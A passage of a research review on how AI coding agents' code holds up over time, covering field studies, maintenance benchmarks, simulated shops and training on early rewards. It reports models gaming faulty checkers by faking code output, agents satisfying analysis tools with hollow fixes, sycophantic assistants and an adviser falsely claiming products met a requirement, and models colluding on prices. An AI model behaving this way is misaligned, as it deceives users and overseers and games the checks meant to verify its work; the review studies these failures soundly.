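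The pattern was similar along the rest of the curve. With eight months of follow-up, 8 of the 22 analyses across repositories found that developers changed Devin's code sooner, compared with 3 in the full sample. In the smaller sample with only 150 days of follow-up, 5 did. Within repositories, no analysis found a difference with five, eight or ten months of follow-up.

A company could easily misread a difference between an agent's failure rates at three months and at nine. Unless both rates cover the same pieces of work, the difference may come from the work rather than the longer wait.

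Only 3 of the supervised agents' 1,055 pull requests were old enough to follow for eight months, but 760 were old enough to follow for six. Developers changed the agents' code later than people's in 17 of the 44 analyses of those 760, and sooner in none. Nobody has yet tested a wait of a year or more.

### Which findings survived

Code from the supervised agents lasted at least as long as people's in nearly every analysis. This result applies mainly to Copilot, the only agent that differed clearly from people when the researchers compared lines within repositories (a ratio of 0.65). For Devin, no clear difference remained, but only 31 repositories contained both its code and people's. With that few, the study could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more, so it can't show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's.

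People also did most of the later work on agents' code, by every measure the researchers used. For example, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed that code.

Rahman and colleagues neither confirmed nor ruled out the higher rate of corrections when they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. The ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they identified corrections by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. The second figure deserves more weight because the language models agreed with human labels far better than the keywords did, and it is close to the earlier 1.49. But neither figure is distinguishable from 1, which would mean no difference. After allowing for the classifiers' errors, the researchers estimated that corrections made up about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code and about a quarter of those that changed people's code.

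Two studies with different methods found about 1.5 times as many fixes for agents' code as for people's. The best attempt to check one of them also found more fixes for agents' code, but the result was too imprecise to be conclusive. It therefore seems more likely than not that code from the agents of 2025 had modestly more fixes, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. Even if the difference is real, it is about two extra fixes per hundred merges in the first month.

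### When the gap appears

How long to wait before comparing an agent with people depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Source | Ratio, agents to people | When the gap appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fix to a pull request | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 1.62 | From the first day |
| Line changed by a bug fix | Xia and Miller | 1.51 | Almost immediately |
| Line changed for any reason | Rahman and colleagues | 0.83 | After two weeks, then widening |

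Xia and Miller report that the curves for corrective changes to agents' and people's code run roughly parallel after the first few weeks. If so, most of the extra corrections to agents' code come early, although a test that divided the follow-up at day 21 did not confirm this. A month may therefore be enough to show that an agent's code needs more fixes than people's, but not how many it will eventually need, because both curves keep rising.

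One reason the extra fixes might come early is that agents' code gets little checking before it is merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits introduced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line as people's commits did. An automatic scanner could have reported those warnings the same day.

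The other possibility is that some early fixes are continuations of unfinished work. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. Rahman and colleagues examined a sample of 20 such commits and found that 14 continued the work of the original pull request, either on the same task or on the next in a series. If an agent delivers a job in several parts, the second may look like a fix to the first.

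### Slower effects on a whole project

All these studies check individual changes for problems, so they miss damage that can't be traced to any single change. If an agent adds a hundred features that each work but are slightly more complicated than necessary, nobody may ever fix or revert any of them, yet every later task takes longer.

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They compared each project's changes after adoption with changes over the same period in similar projects that adopted Cursor later or never. The method assumes that the two groups would have developed in parallel without Cursor, which might be wrong if, say, teams adopt Cursor just as they begin a burst of new work.

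In Xia and Miller's summary of results from 807 repositories, development sped up only temporarily with Cursor. The code became more complex and drew more warnings from automatic tools. Both effects lasted and eventually slowed the projects down. A team that judged Cursor in the early months would have seen most of the benefit but little of the harm.

Xia and Miller also found that when agents had written 10 percentage points more of a project's code by the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was about as large for commits by people, so the pattern wasn't just agents fixing their own code. This is only a correlation, and a team in a rush might both use agents more and make more mistakes.

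### Which agents these figures describe

The AIDev studies cover pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Xia and Miller's data run until the end of May 2026, so they could follow code for a full 180 days only if developers had merged it by early December 2025. The figures above therefore mostly describe agents of 2025, with some evidence from the first months of 2026.

Agents may have changed a lot even within that period. In Rahman and colleagues' first study, the hazard ratio for Devin was 0.95 over the whole period but 0.61 for pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. The difference could reflect a better agent or different tasks. It could also be chance, because the later group included only 133 pull requests.

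The researchers can't simply keep following the same projects, either. In the first half of 2026, Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 repositories that Rahman and colleagues had studied, and 724 of its 780 pull requests there went to a single repository. Over the same months, developers on GitHub merged about 76,000 pull requests from Jules, a newer agent from Google that isn't in AIDev. A comparison with a 180-day window can't be ready before June 2027 for code that agents are delivering in December 2026.

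## What do benchmarks find when the work continues after the first task?

Field studies have to wait for developers to come back to an agent's code, but a benchmark can cover months of a project's history in the time the agent takes to do the tasks. Researchers give the agent a task, keep whatever code it hands in, and immediately give it another task that builds on that code. If the first task's code has hidden faults or is hard to extend, the later tasks should go worse.

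This speeds up the clock that counts later changes, but not the clocks that count days and use. No month ends during a benchmark, and no customers use the program. The faulty billing cache would be found only if a later task, or one of its tests, ran month-end invoicing.

The method also depends on the agent building on its own earlier work, and some benchmarks with long or linked tasks don't require that. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 48 tasks, each of which was to turn one release of a Python project into the next, changing 21 files on average. In early 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 25% of them. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9%, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of single bug fixes. (Le and colleagues call 25% the best result, but their results include 39.6% for GLM-4.7 and 37.5% for GLM-5 with one of the two agent programs they tried.) The tasks that no system solved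 averaged about 15 pull requests each, and the easiest averaged fewer than two. *SWE-EVO* tests breadth more than delay, because the agent submits its work once and never has to build on it.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges tasks in sequences, in which commands, file locations or a user's preferences change from one version to the next. But each software task starts from a prepared copy of the code, not from the agent's last attempt. The paper also reports the share of sequences in which the agent solves every task. That share falls as sequences get longer, even if no task affects another. For example, an agent that solves 80% of separate tasks would solve five in a row only about 33% of the time.

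### Twenty rounds towards a fixed target

Each of the 100 tasks in SWE-CI, the code maintenance benchmark that Chen and colleagues published in March 2026, consists of two versions of a real project, months apart. The agent starts with the older version and tries to reach the newer one. One copy of the model, the architect, sees which of the newer version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A second copy, the programmer, changes the code to meet them without running any tests. The tests then run, and the architect starts the next round, up to a maximum of 20.

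Chen and colleagues score the code after each round by how much of the gap it has closed. If the old version passes 200 tests and the new one 250, code that passes 230 scores 0.6. Code that passes fewer tests than the old version gets a negative score, so 150 passes would score −0.25. EvoScore combines the scores *a* from *n* rounds into a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γⁿ·aₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

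With γ (gamma) set to 1, every round counts equally, so an agent that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three rounds averages 0.6, the same as one that scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With γ set to 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8. The declining agent then gets (1.8 + 2.4 + 2.4) / 14 = 0.47, and the improving one gets (0.6 + 2.4 + 7.2) / 14 = 0.73.

As Chen and colleagues raised γ, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fell in the ranking of 20 models, the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose, and Claude and Doubao stayed about level. They interpret a rise as a sign that the provider puts more weight on maintainability. That seems too strong, because the target is fixed and each round's requirements are whatever remains of the same gap. As γ grows, EvoScore approaches the score of the last round alone, so a model rises if it finishes better than it starts, relative to its rivals. Either clean early code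 or a slow start followed by persistence would produce that pattern.

Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks (a zero-regression rate below 0.25). Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, had a rate above 0.5. These rates depend on how many rounds a model needs. A model that breaks something in 7% of its rounds has a 23% chance of completing 20 rounds without a regression, but a 56% chance of completing eight. Stronger models tended to finish early, so part of their lead may come from having fewer chances to break anything.

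The tests exposed these regressions at the end of the same round, and the programmer might have avoided many of them if it had been allowed to run the tests itself.

### Programs that grow from an empty folder

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) object that an agent in a benchmark like SWE-CI works inside a structure that people designed, so it never faces the consequences of its own early design decisions. Their 36 problems start from an empty folder and have 196 checkpoints in total, each of which adds requirements. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files for text. The second checkpoint adds two more programming languages, the third adds searches by code structure, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program at the start has to rewrite much of it. The agent sees only a description of the program's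 outward behaviour, not the tests, and it starts each checkpoint with the existing code but no memory of writing it.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints under a strict count that requires every test from the current and all earlier checkpoints to pass. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints and the core tests at 66.8%. Across all models, the share of checkpoints where the core tests passed fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

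Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed, using two scores called erosion and verbosity. To calculate erosion, they multiply each function's cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) by the square root of its length, then take the share of the total that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints because the model kept adding near-identical branches. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns.

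| | Agents | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The comparison of speeds is rough because an agent's step covers a whole new set of features, while an open-source project's step is only the gap between two sampled commits.

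The benchmark's results give little support to the idea that eroded code makes later tasks fail. When Orlanski and colleagues added a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it solved by the strict count also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote cleaner code with the prompt and solved exactly as many checkpoints as before. The prompt may have distracted the models from the task, which would hide some of the benefit of cleaner code. Even so, if erosion were a major cause of failure within a handful of checkpoints, cutting it by more than half should have helped GPT-5.5 solve more of them.

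Results for newer models show a similar lack of connection. These are from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* as of 21 November 2026, with GPT-5.5 for comparison:

| Model and reasoning effort | Checkpoints solved (strict) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
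| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

With more reasoning, Opus 5.5 wrote much cleaner code but solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The code from GPT-6 Astra's best run was less verbose than the average human project, but still more eroded.

The top score has risen only slightly, from GPT-5.5's 29 of the 196 checkpoints to GPT-6 Astra's 32. Agents may have made little progress at extending their own programs. But some of the hidden tests may also check details that the descriptions leave open, and even a very skilled agent couldn't reliably pass those.

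### The same task on two histories

An agent's pass rate may fall along a sequence because the later tasks are harder, rather than because of the agent's earlier work. Two teams controlled for this by giving an agent the same later task twice, once on code people had written and once on code the agent had written.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the larger experiment, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences from 50 Python projects, each with three real changes. For the second and third changes, the agent starts either from the developers' versions of the earlier changes or from its own. Pan and colleagues tested five agent programs with two models from mid-2026, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

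Agents solved the later task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of program and model did worse. On the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. When Pan and colleagues also required every test from the earlier changes to pass, the cost rose to 14.0 points. They then split the pairs by whether the code the agent inherited from itself already failed any of those earlier tests:

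| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Passes, and hasn't already solved the next task | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

The whole net loss comes from the first row. Part of that loss is automatic, because an agent that inherits a failing test must fix it to succeed by this measure, and nobody told the agent that the test was failing. But the failures also interfered with new work, as the success rate on the later task itself was 7.6 percentage points lower in the same group.

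One of the projects reads files that list changes to code. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. Its version dropped the line endings and failed tests that the agent never saw. For the next change, it copied the faulty logic into a second place and failed again. When it started from the developers' code instead, the same agent got that change right.

The other experiment suggests the opposite. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four existing benchmarks and blanked out the functions each one involved. An agent rewrote them from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed all the tests that the original code passed and still failed the tests for the later fix. The agent then attempted that fix on its own version and on the original. The researchers call this set-up CodeThread.

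Later fixes succeeded less often on the agents' own code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, even though that code had passed its tests. The largest drop was 13.1 points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to many files. The success rate was the same in one combination and higher on the agents' own code in three.

The 13.1 figure is the most extreme of 16 results, and some of the others are based on as few as 16 tasks. The average drop across the 406 tasks that all four models had in common is about 5.5 points. It ranges from zero for GPT-5 to almost 10 for GLM 4.7, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 at about 6. The drop probably isn't due to chance. Across the full set of tasks, there were 454 cases where the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64% of them it succeeded on the human version.

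The two experiments therefore found almost the same average negative effect, but in SWE-Maintain it appeared in code that had failed a test, while in CodeThread it appeared in code that had passed.

### What could explain the difference

Passing meant different things in the two experiments. Pan and colleagues used hidden tests for the exact behaviour the earlier task had asked for, and reviewers traced each test to a requirement. Patel and colleagues relied on the project's existing tests, which may not cover how a function handles bad input. They could link only one specific habit to later failures, and it involved this kind of input handling. Agents sometimes added a check that rejected input the original accepted, or returned an empty value where the original raised an error. When the agent's code differed in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times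 as high. So some of the code that passed in CodeThread may have contained faults that stricter tests would have caught, and that code would have belonged in SWE-Maintain's failing group.

This can't be the full explanation, because a language model that examined the failures on agents' code traced only about a fifth of them to such differences, and Patel and colleagues could not explain most of the rest.

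CodeThread's later tasks were also more closely tied to the earlier work, since the fix always concerned functions the agent had just written. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes had nothing to do with the earlier ones, and half of the changes in the benchmark were 17 lines or shorter. A small change to another part of the program can succeed almost regardless of how good the earlier work was.

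Some of the drop in performance in CodeThread may not be the agent's fault. Users wrote the bug reports about the original code, and developers wrote the tests to fit it. An agent's version might fail slightly differently from the report's description, or raise a different type of error from the one the test expects. The models may also have seen the original code in training. Pan and colleagues point out that any advantage from this familiarity should also have appeared in their experiment, including where the inherited code passed, but it didn't.

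Newer models might write code that is easier to build on. The two experiments had no models in common, so we can't check this. But GPT-5 showed no overall loss in CodeThread, which suggests that a loss isn't inevitable.

The results conflict less than the headline figures suggest. The +2.7 points in SWE-Maintain is for a measure that counts a run as successful only if the earlier tests still pass at the end. On the later task alone, in the same 619 pairs, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. A true drop of two or three points on code that had passed its tests would fit that interval and wouldn't be far from CodeThread's average.

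### Waiting or testing

If Pan and colleagues are right, most problems in later tasks are a reason to test more thoroughly from the start. Two-thirds of the versions the agents inherited already failed an earlier test. In 28% of those failing versions, the agent had produced no valid change, which anyone would notice immediately. A company would gain most by writing good tests for each task and rerunning them all after every later change.

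If CodeThread is right, code can pass its tests and still make the next task harder, so a team would learn something from seeing how later work goes. But the team could test for the one mechanism CodeThread identifies as soon as the code is handed in, by giving the new function bad input, so the argument for waiting depends on the failures that nobody has explained.

Inspecting the code's structure is a poor substitute for either. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of the agent's first change, including complexity and length, did not predict which later tasks would fail. Pan and colleagues found the same for six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity. These findings and the prompt experiment in SlopCodeBench make it doubtful that a complexity score taken at hand-in can predict problems over the next few tasks. Complexity may still matter over hundreds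 of changes, but no benchmark here tests nearly that many.

SWE-Maintain does include a fault that two rounds of testing missed. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had dropped a built-in function. The developer restored the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places the task concerned. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Later code from the project's history used the old name, and 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version.

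Replaying history exaggerates this apparent latent failure. The later code used that name because the developer had defined it. Someone working with the agent's version would probably have seen the error the first time they ran their own code, and fixed it quickly.

### When people extend the code

All these benchmarks ask whether an agent can build on an agent's work. People might find the same code harder to follow, or easier.

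In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for other developers to extend. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of about the same quality.

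The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. With 75 people, it had an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Another 150 people were assigned to the second phase but never submitted a working solution. Most of them may have dropped out for ordinary reasons, since many people in the first phase never started either, but the comparison leaves out anyone who gave up because of the code they had inherited.

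Its AI-assisted code also came from late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that completed lines or answered questions. Borg and colleagues didn't see anyone hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. A person who writes code with an assistant reads at least some of it, and this may be what keeps the code easy to extend. The result fits SWE-Maintain's, since every version had to pass acceptance tests before anyone inherited it, but it can't establish whether code written by agents working alone is easy to extend.

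### A simulated year in business

Software tasks come with tests, so an evaluator can judge each one when it ends. But a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after the seller makes them, as *AutoVend* (2026) notes. Several recent benchmarks therefore let an agent run a simulated shop and judge it mainly by the money it has accumulated.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), the first of this line, has an agent run a single vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent wrongly believed that its orders had arrived and told a sub-agent to stock the machine with them. When this failed, it looked for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. It then complained by email that the daily fees continued. Checking the stock would have revealed the original mistake immediately.

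A later version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The score is the average over five runs. Averaging matters because language models play the suppliers, and *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that this makes each run partly random.

Scoring an agent after a year of simulated trading avoids some of the mistakes of judging it early. Suppose one agent spends $300 on stock on day 29 and its rival lets the machine run empty. On day 30 the first agent has less cash and looks worse, but by day 60 it has probably overtaken its rival. However, the final balance is a single number per run, and it doesn't show which decision was good. SWE-Maintain gave 200 separate verdicts on later tasks for nearly every agent it tested.

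Waiting longer also can't correct a measure that leaves something out. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models began to coordinate their prices, although GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had proposed. If such a deal held, customers would pay more all year, and the final balance would count this harm to them as profit.

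## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded before failures show?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its attempts at many tasks, so judging an attempt also changes the agent, whereas a benchmark only measures it. If the trainers set each reward at some time T, such as when the tests finish, two methods whose results differ only after T earn the same reward, and training does not teach the agent to prefer the one whose results last. If one method passes slightly more often at T than another, training favours it, whatever happens later.

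Suppose a coding agent can work carefully or hastily. When it works carefully, 90% of its changes pass the tests and 2% of those fail later. When it works hastily, it puts all its effort into what the tests are likely to cover, so 93% pass, but 15% of those fail later. Careful work therefore passes and keeps working 88% of the time (0.90 × 0.98), compared with 79% for hasty work (0.93 × 0.85). If the agent is rewarded at hand-in, hasty work is rewarded three percentage points more often than careful work, even though it lasts nine percentage points less often.

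If the agent starts by using each way half the time, its pass rate is 91.5% and its rate of lasting success is 83.6%. As training shifts it towards the hasty way, the pass rate rises to 93% while lasting success falls to 79%. The trainers see only the pass rate, so they think the agent is improving. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend the later failures or know about them.

Hasty work should rank higher only if less than about 5% of its passes fail later. But the trainers can rank hasty and careful work correctly before every failure shows. If half of the remaining hidden faults surface every 30 days, as in the earlier example of 1,000 changes, careful work ranks higher from about day 12, when only a quarter of the failures have shown.

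### Checkers that keep making the same mistake

When a faulty change passes its tests, the checker has made an error. In several earlier experiments, random errors mostly just slowed training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that follow a pattern.

Researchers trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always calculate the right answer, so they could reward the models using a deliberately faulty checker and still measure their true accuracy. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

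| Checker's mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Rises more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

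The models could recover from wrong rejections by finding another way to give correct answers. In one extreme test, where the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Wrong acceptances do more damage because the model no longer gains anything by answering correctly. The checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

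Whether accuracy stalled or collapsed depended on the behaviour that came with the accepted word. The models used "Certainly" as an opening and then did mostly correct arithmetic. But when they used "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training rewarded them for not doing the sum.

Latent faults in agents' code probably resemble the stalling cases more closely, because the code still has to pass its tests. Training can degrade only what the tests don't cover. In the example above, lasting success falls only to 79%.

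However, a low error rate at the start of training doesn't guarantee that a checker will do little harm. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. The error rate also shifts as the model learns. In the example, the share of passing changes that fail later grows from 8.6% to 15%, so a trainer can't assume that the rate of latent failures measured before training will stay the same.

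When Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker on one step in ten, the models that had stalled mostly recovered, but the one that was collapsing needed it on every second step. If this carries over to agents, trainers might need late verdicts on only a sample of the work. But the experiments used small models, simple arithmetic and artificial errors, and the accurate verdicts arrived immediately.

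### Advice that people regret

Advice can also be approved too early, because users often rate it before they find out how it turned out. Developers train on such ratings using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people, or a model standing in for them, compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared training on these early ratings with training on ratings from evaluators who had seen the consequences.

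They define the user's utility as the sum of what follows the conversation:

U = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᴺ·r_N

Here *r* is how well each step turns out for the user, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The foresight value is the utility the user expects, given their beliefs when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is the utility predicted by a model of the world that the adviser's words can't influence. Better advice can raise both values, but making the user too optimistic can raise only the foresight value.

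Liang and colleagues also prove that comparing two advisers over N steps, instead of over the whole future, introduces an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the bound after 50 steps is 0.05 out of a maximum total utility of 10 when γ is 0.9, but about 60 out of 100 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore strong only if late harm counts for little, and someone worried about deferred harm would dispute that assumption.

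To test the idea, the researchers built three imaginary services, one each for recommending products, restaurants and online courses. The adviser saw three options, each with a price and eight features. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the adviser which options met it. Buying something unsuitable scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.67.

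The advisers were two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and chose the better of two conversations, which gave 10,000 training comparisons for each service. It chose immediately in one version and after seeing a simulated outcome in the other, such as whether the television it had bought really had 8K resolution.

Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction with the Llama-2-7B shopping adviser to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but lowered true utility to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, the simulated users must have bought something unsuitable at least 71% of the time. In one conversation, this adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The adviser that Liang and colleagues trained on simulated outcomes told the user that none of the options had 8K resolution. Satisfaction with this second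 adviser was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to +0.18. Utility was still +0.12 when the adviser's own small model simulated the outcomes. The restaurant and course advisers followed the same pattern.

Some of the damage extended beyond shopping. Training Llama-3-8B on immediate ratings in shopping tasks lowered its accuracy from 57% to 50% on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers. After training on simulated outcomes instead, accuracy was 58%.

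Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try two versions of the Llama-3-8B shopping adviser. Participants rated the adviser right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the adviser again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
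|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have had no idea which adviser was misleading its customers.

These experiments are small and artificial. The models are old, each user had a simple requirement, and people tested only the finished advisers, using prepared replies. Another model produced all the training ratings. Simulated outcomes also include only what the simulator predicts. Liang and colleagues are right that an adviser has no incentive to distort a simulator it can't influence. But if the simulator always misses a certain kind of harm, the adviser can cause that harm in every conversation without losing reward, like the models whose checker always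 accepted "Certainly".

The adviser also knew the "later" outcome during the conversation, because it had the list of features. An evaluator with the same list could have caught the lie without waiting or simulating anything. The experiment is strong evidence against rewarding an adviser based on the judgment of someone who knows only what the adviser told them. It doesn't test advice whose quality depends on events that haven't happened yet.

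### Ratings of real assistants

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

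A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Like the new reward, that trial largely measured whether people approved at the time, so it was unlikely to reveal that the reward had made the model worse.

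The evidence about the cause is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company has not published an experiment that separates these effects. The fault was also clear to OpenAI within two days of the full release. A specific test for flattery would probably have found it before then, but the company's launch checks did not include one.

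In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared users' ratings of conversations with signs in the text that the users had acted on those conversations. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with the assistant Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts the most common type, distorted beliefs, at about 1 in 1,300 in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

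Users gave all three types more thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were well below average when Claude had shaped users' actions or value judgements and the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. For example, some users had sent a message Claude drafted for them and came back to say they regretted it instantly.

The researchers didn't ask the same people twice, so this may not be a real reversal. The signs they searched for often included regret, which partly explains the low ratings. People who rate conversations may also be unusual. The study therefore doesn't show how many users who were happy at first would change their minds.

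The exception was users who had come to believe something false and seemed to have acted on it. They still rated their conversations above average. Most never expressed regret, probably because they never discovered the mistake. Waiting longer to ask for a rating therefore helps only if the user learns something in the meantime.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would encourage such answers. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This reward therefore didn't discourage the behaviour, though it was less harmful than raw thumbs-up ratings might have been. The model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could hide a modest effect in either direction.

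### The missing experiment on coding agents

Most coding agents learn from tests run when they submit their work, as *SPROUT* (2026) notes. Some trainers also reward intermediate steps, but *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises them to keep those rewards consistent with the final tests. One method in the survey rewards good reasoning only if the code passes. In the billing example, the agent would get no extra reward for checking how the month-end job used the cache if no test covered that use.

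If the argument about T is right, agents trained this way should leave more latent faults than agents whose reward includes later evidence. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on tests at hand-in and the other on those tests plus later verdicts, then count the faults that surface in each copy's work after it passes the hand-in tests. A search of the literature found no such experiment, though one may exist. Pan and colleagues' benchmark could supply the later verdicts because it runs later tasks on the agent's own code, but they used it only to evaluate models that were already trained.

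The indirect evidence is mixed. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve, so most would have missed a decline in the others. The review also found that models exploit rewards based on a single automatic measure. For example, some learned to write trivial code, and some made fixes that passed a code-analysis tool's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers.

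Kadam then tested ten techniques on four models. When a model kept revising its code to satisfy an analysis tool, the tool reported fewer problems, but a language model acting as judge rated the code lower for all four models. This fits the general mechanism, in which optimising one measure harms what it leaves out. But the judge's ratings were available as soon as the tool's reports, so the result isn't evidence about delay.

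Tests of whether code works can miss many latent faults. On SusVibes, a benchmark that checks security as well as function, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. A reward based only on function would count all of that code as a success. This doesn't show that such rewards caused the flaws, because the models might have written equally insecure code before training. Among the thirteen current models Kadam compared, the more capable ones also wrote more secure and more maintainable code. If early rewards encourage latent faults, other improvements seem to have outweighed the effect so far, at least for the faults these benchmarks measure.

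### Rewards that look further than the task

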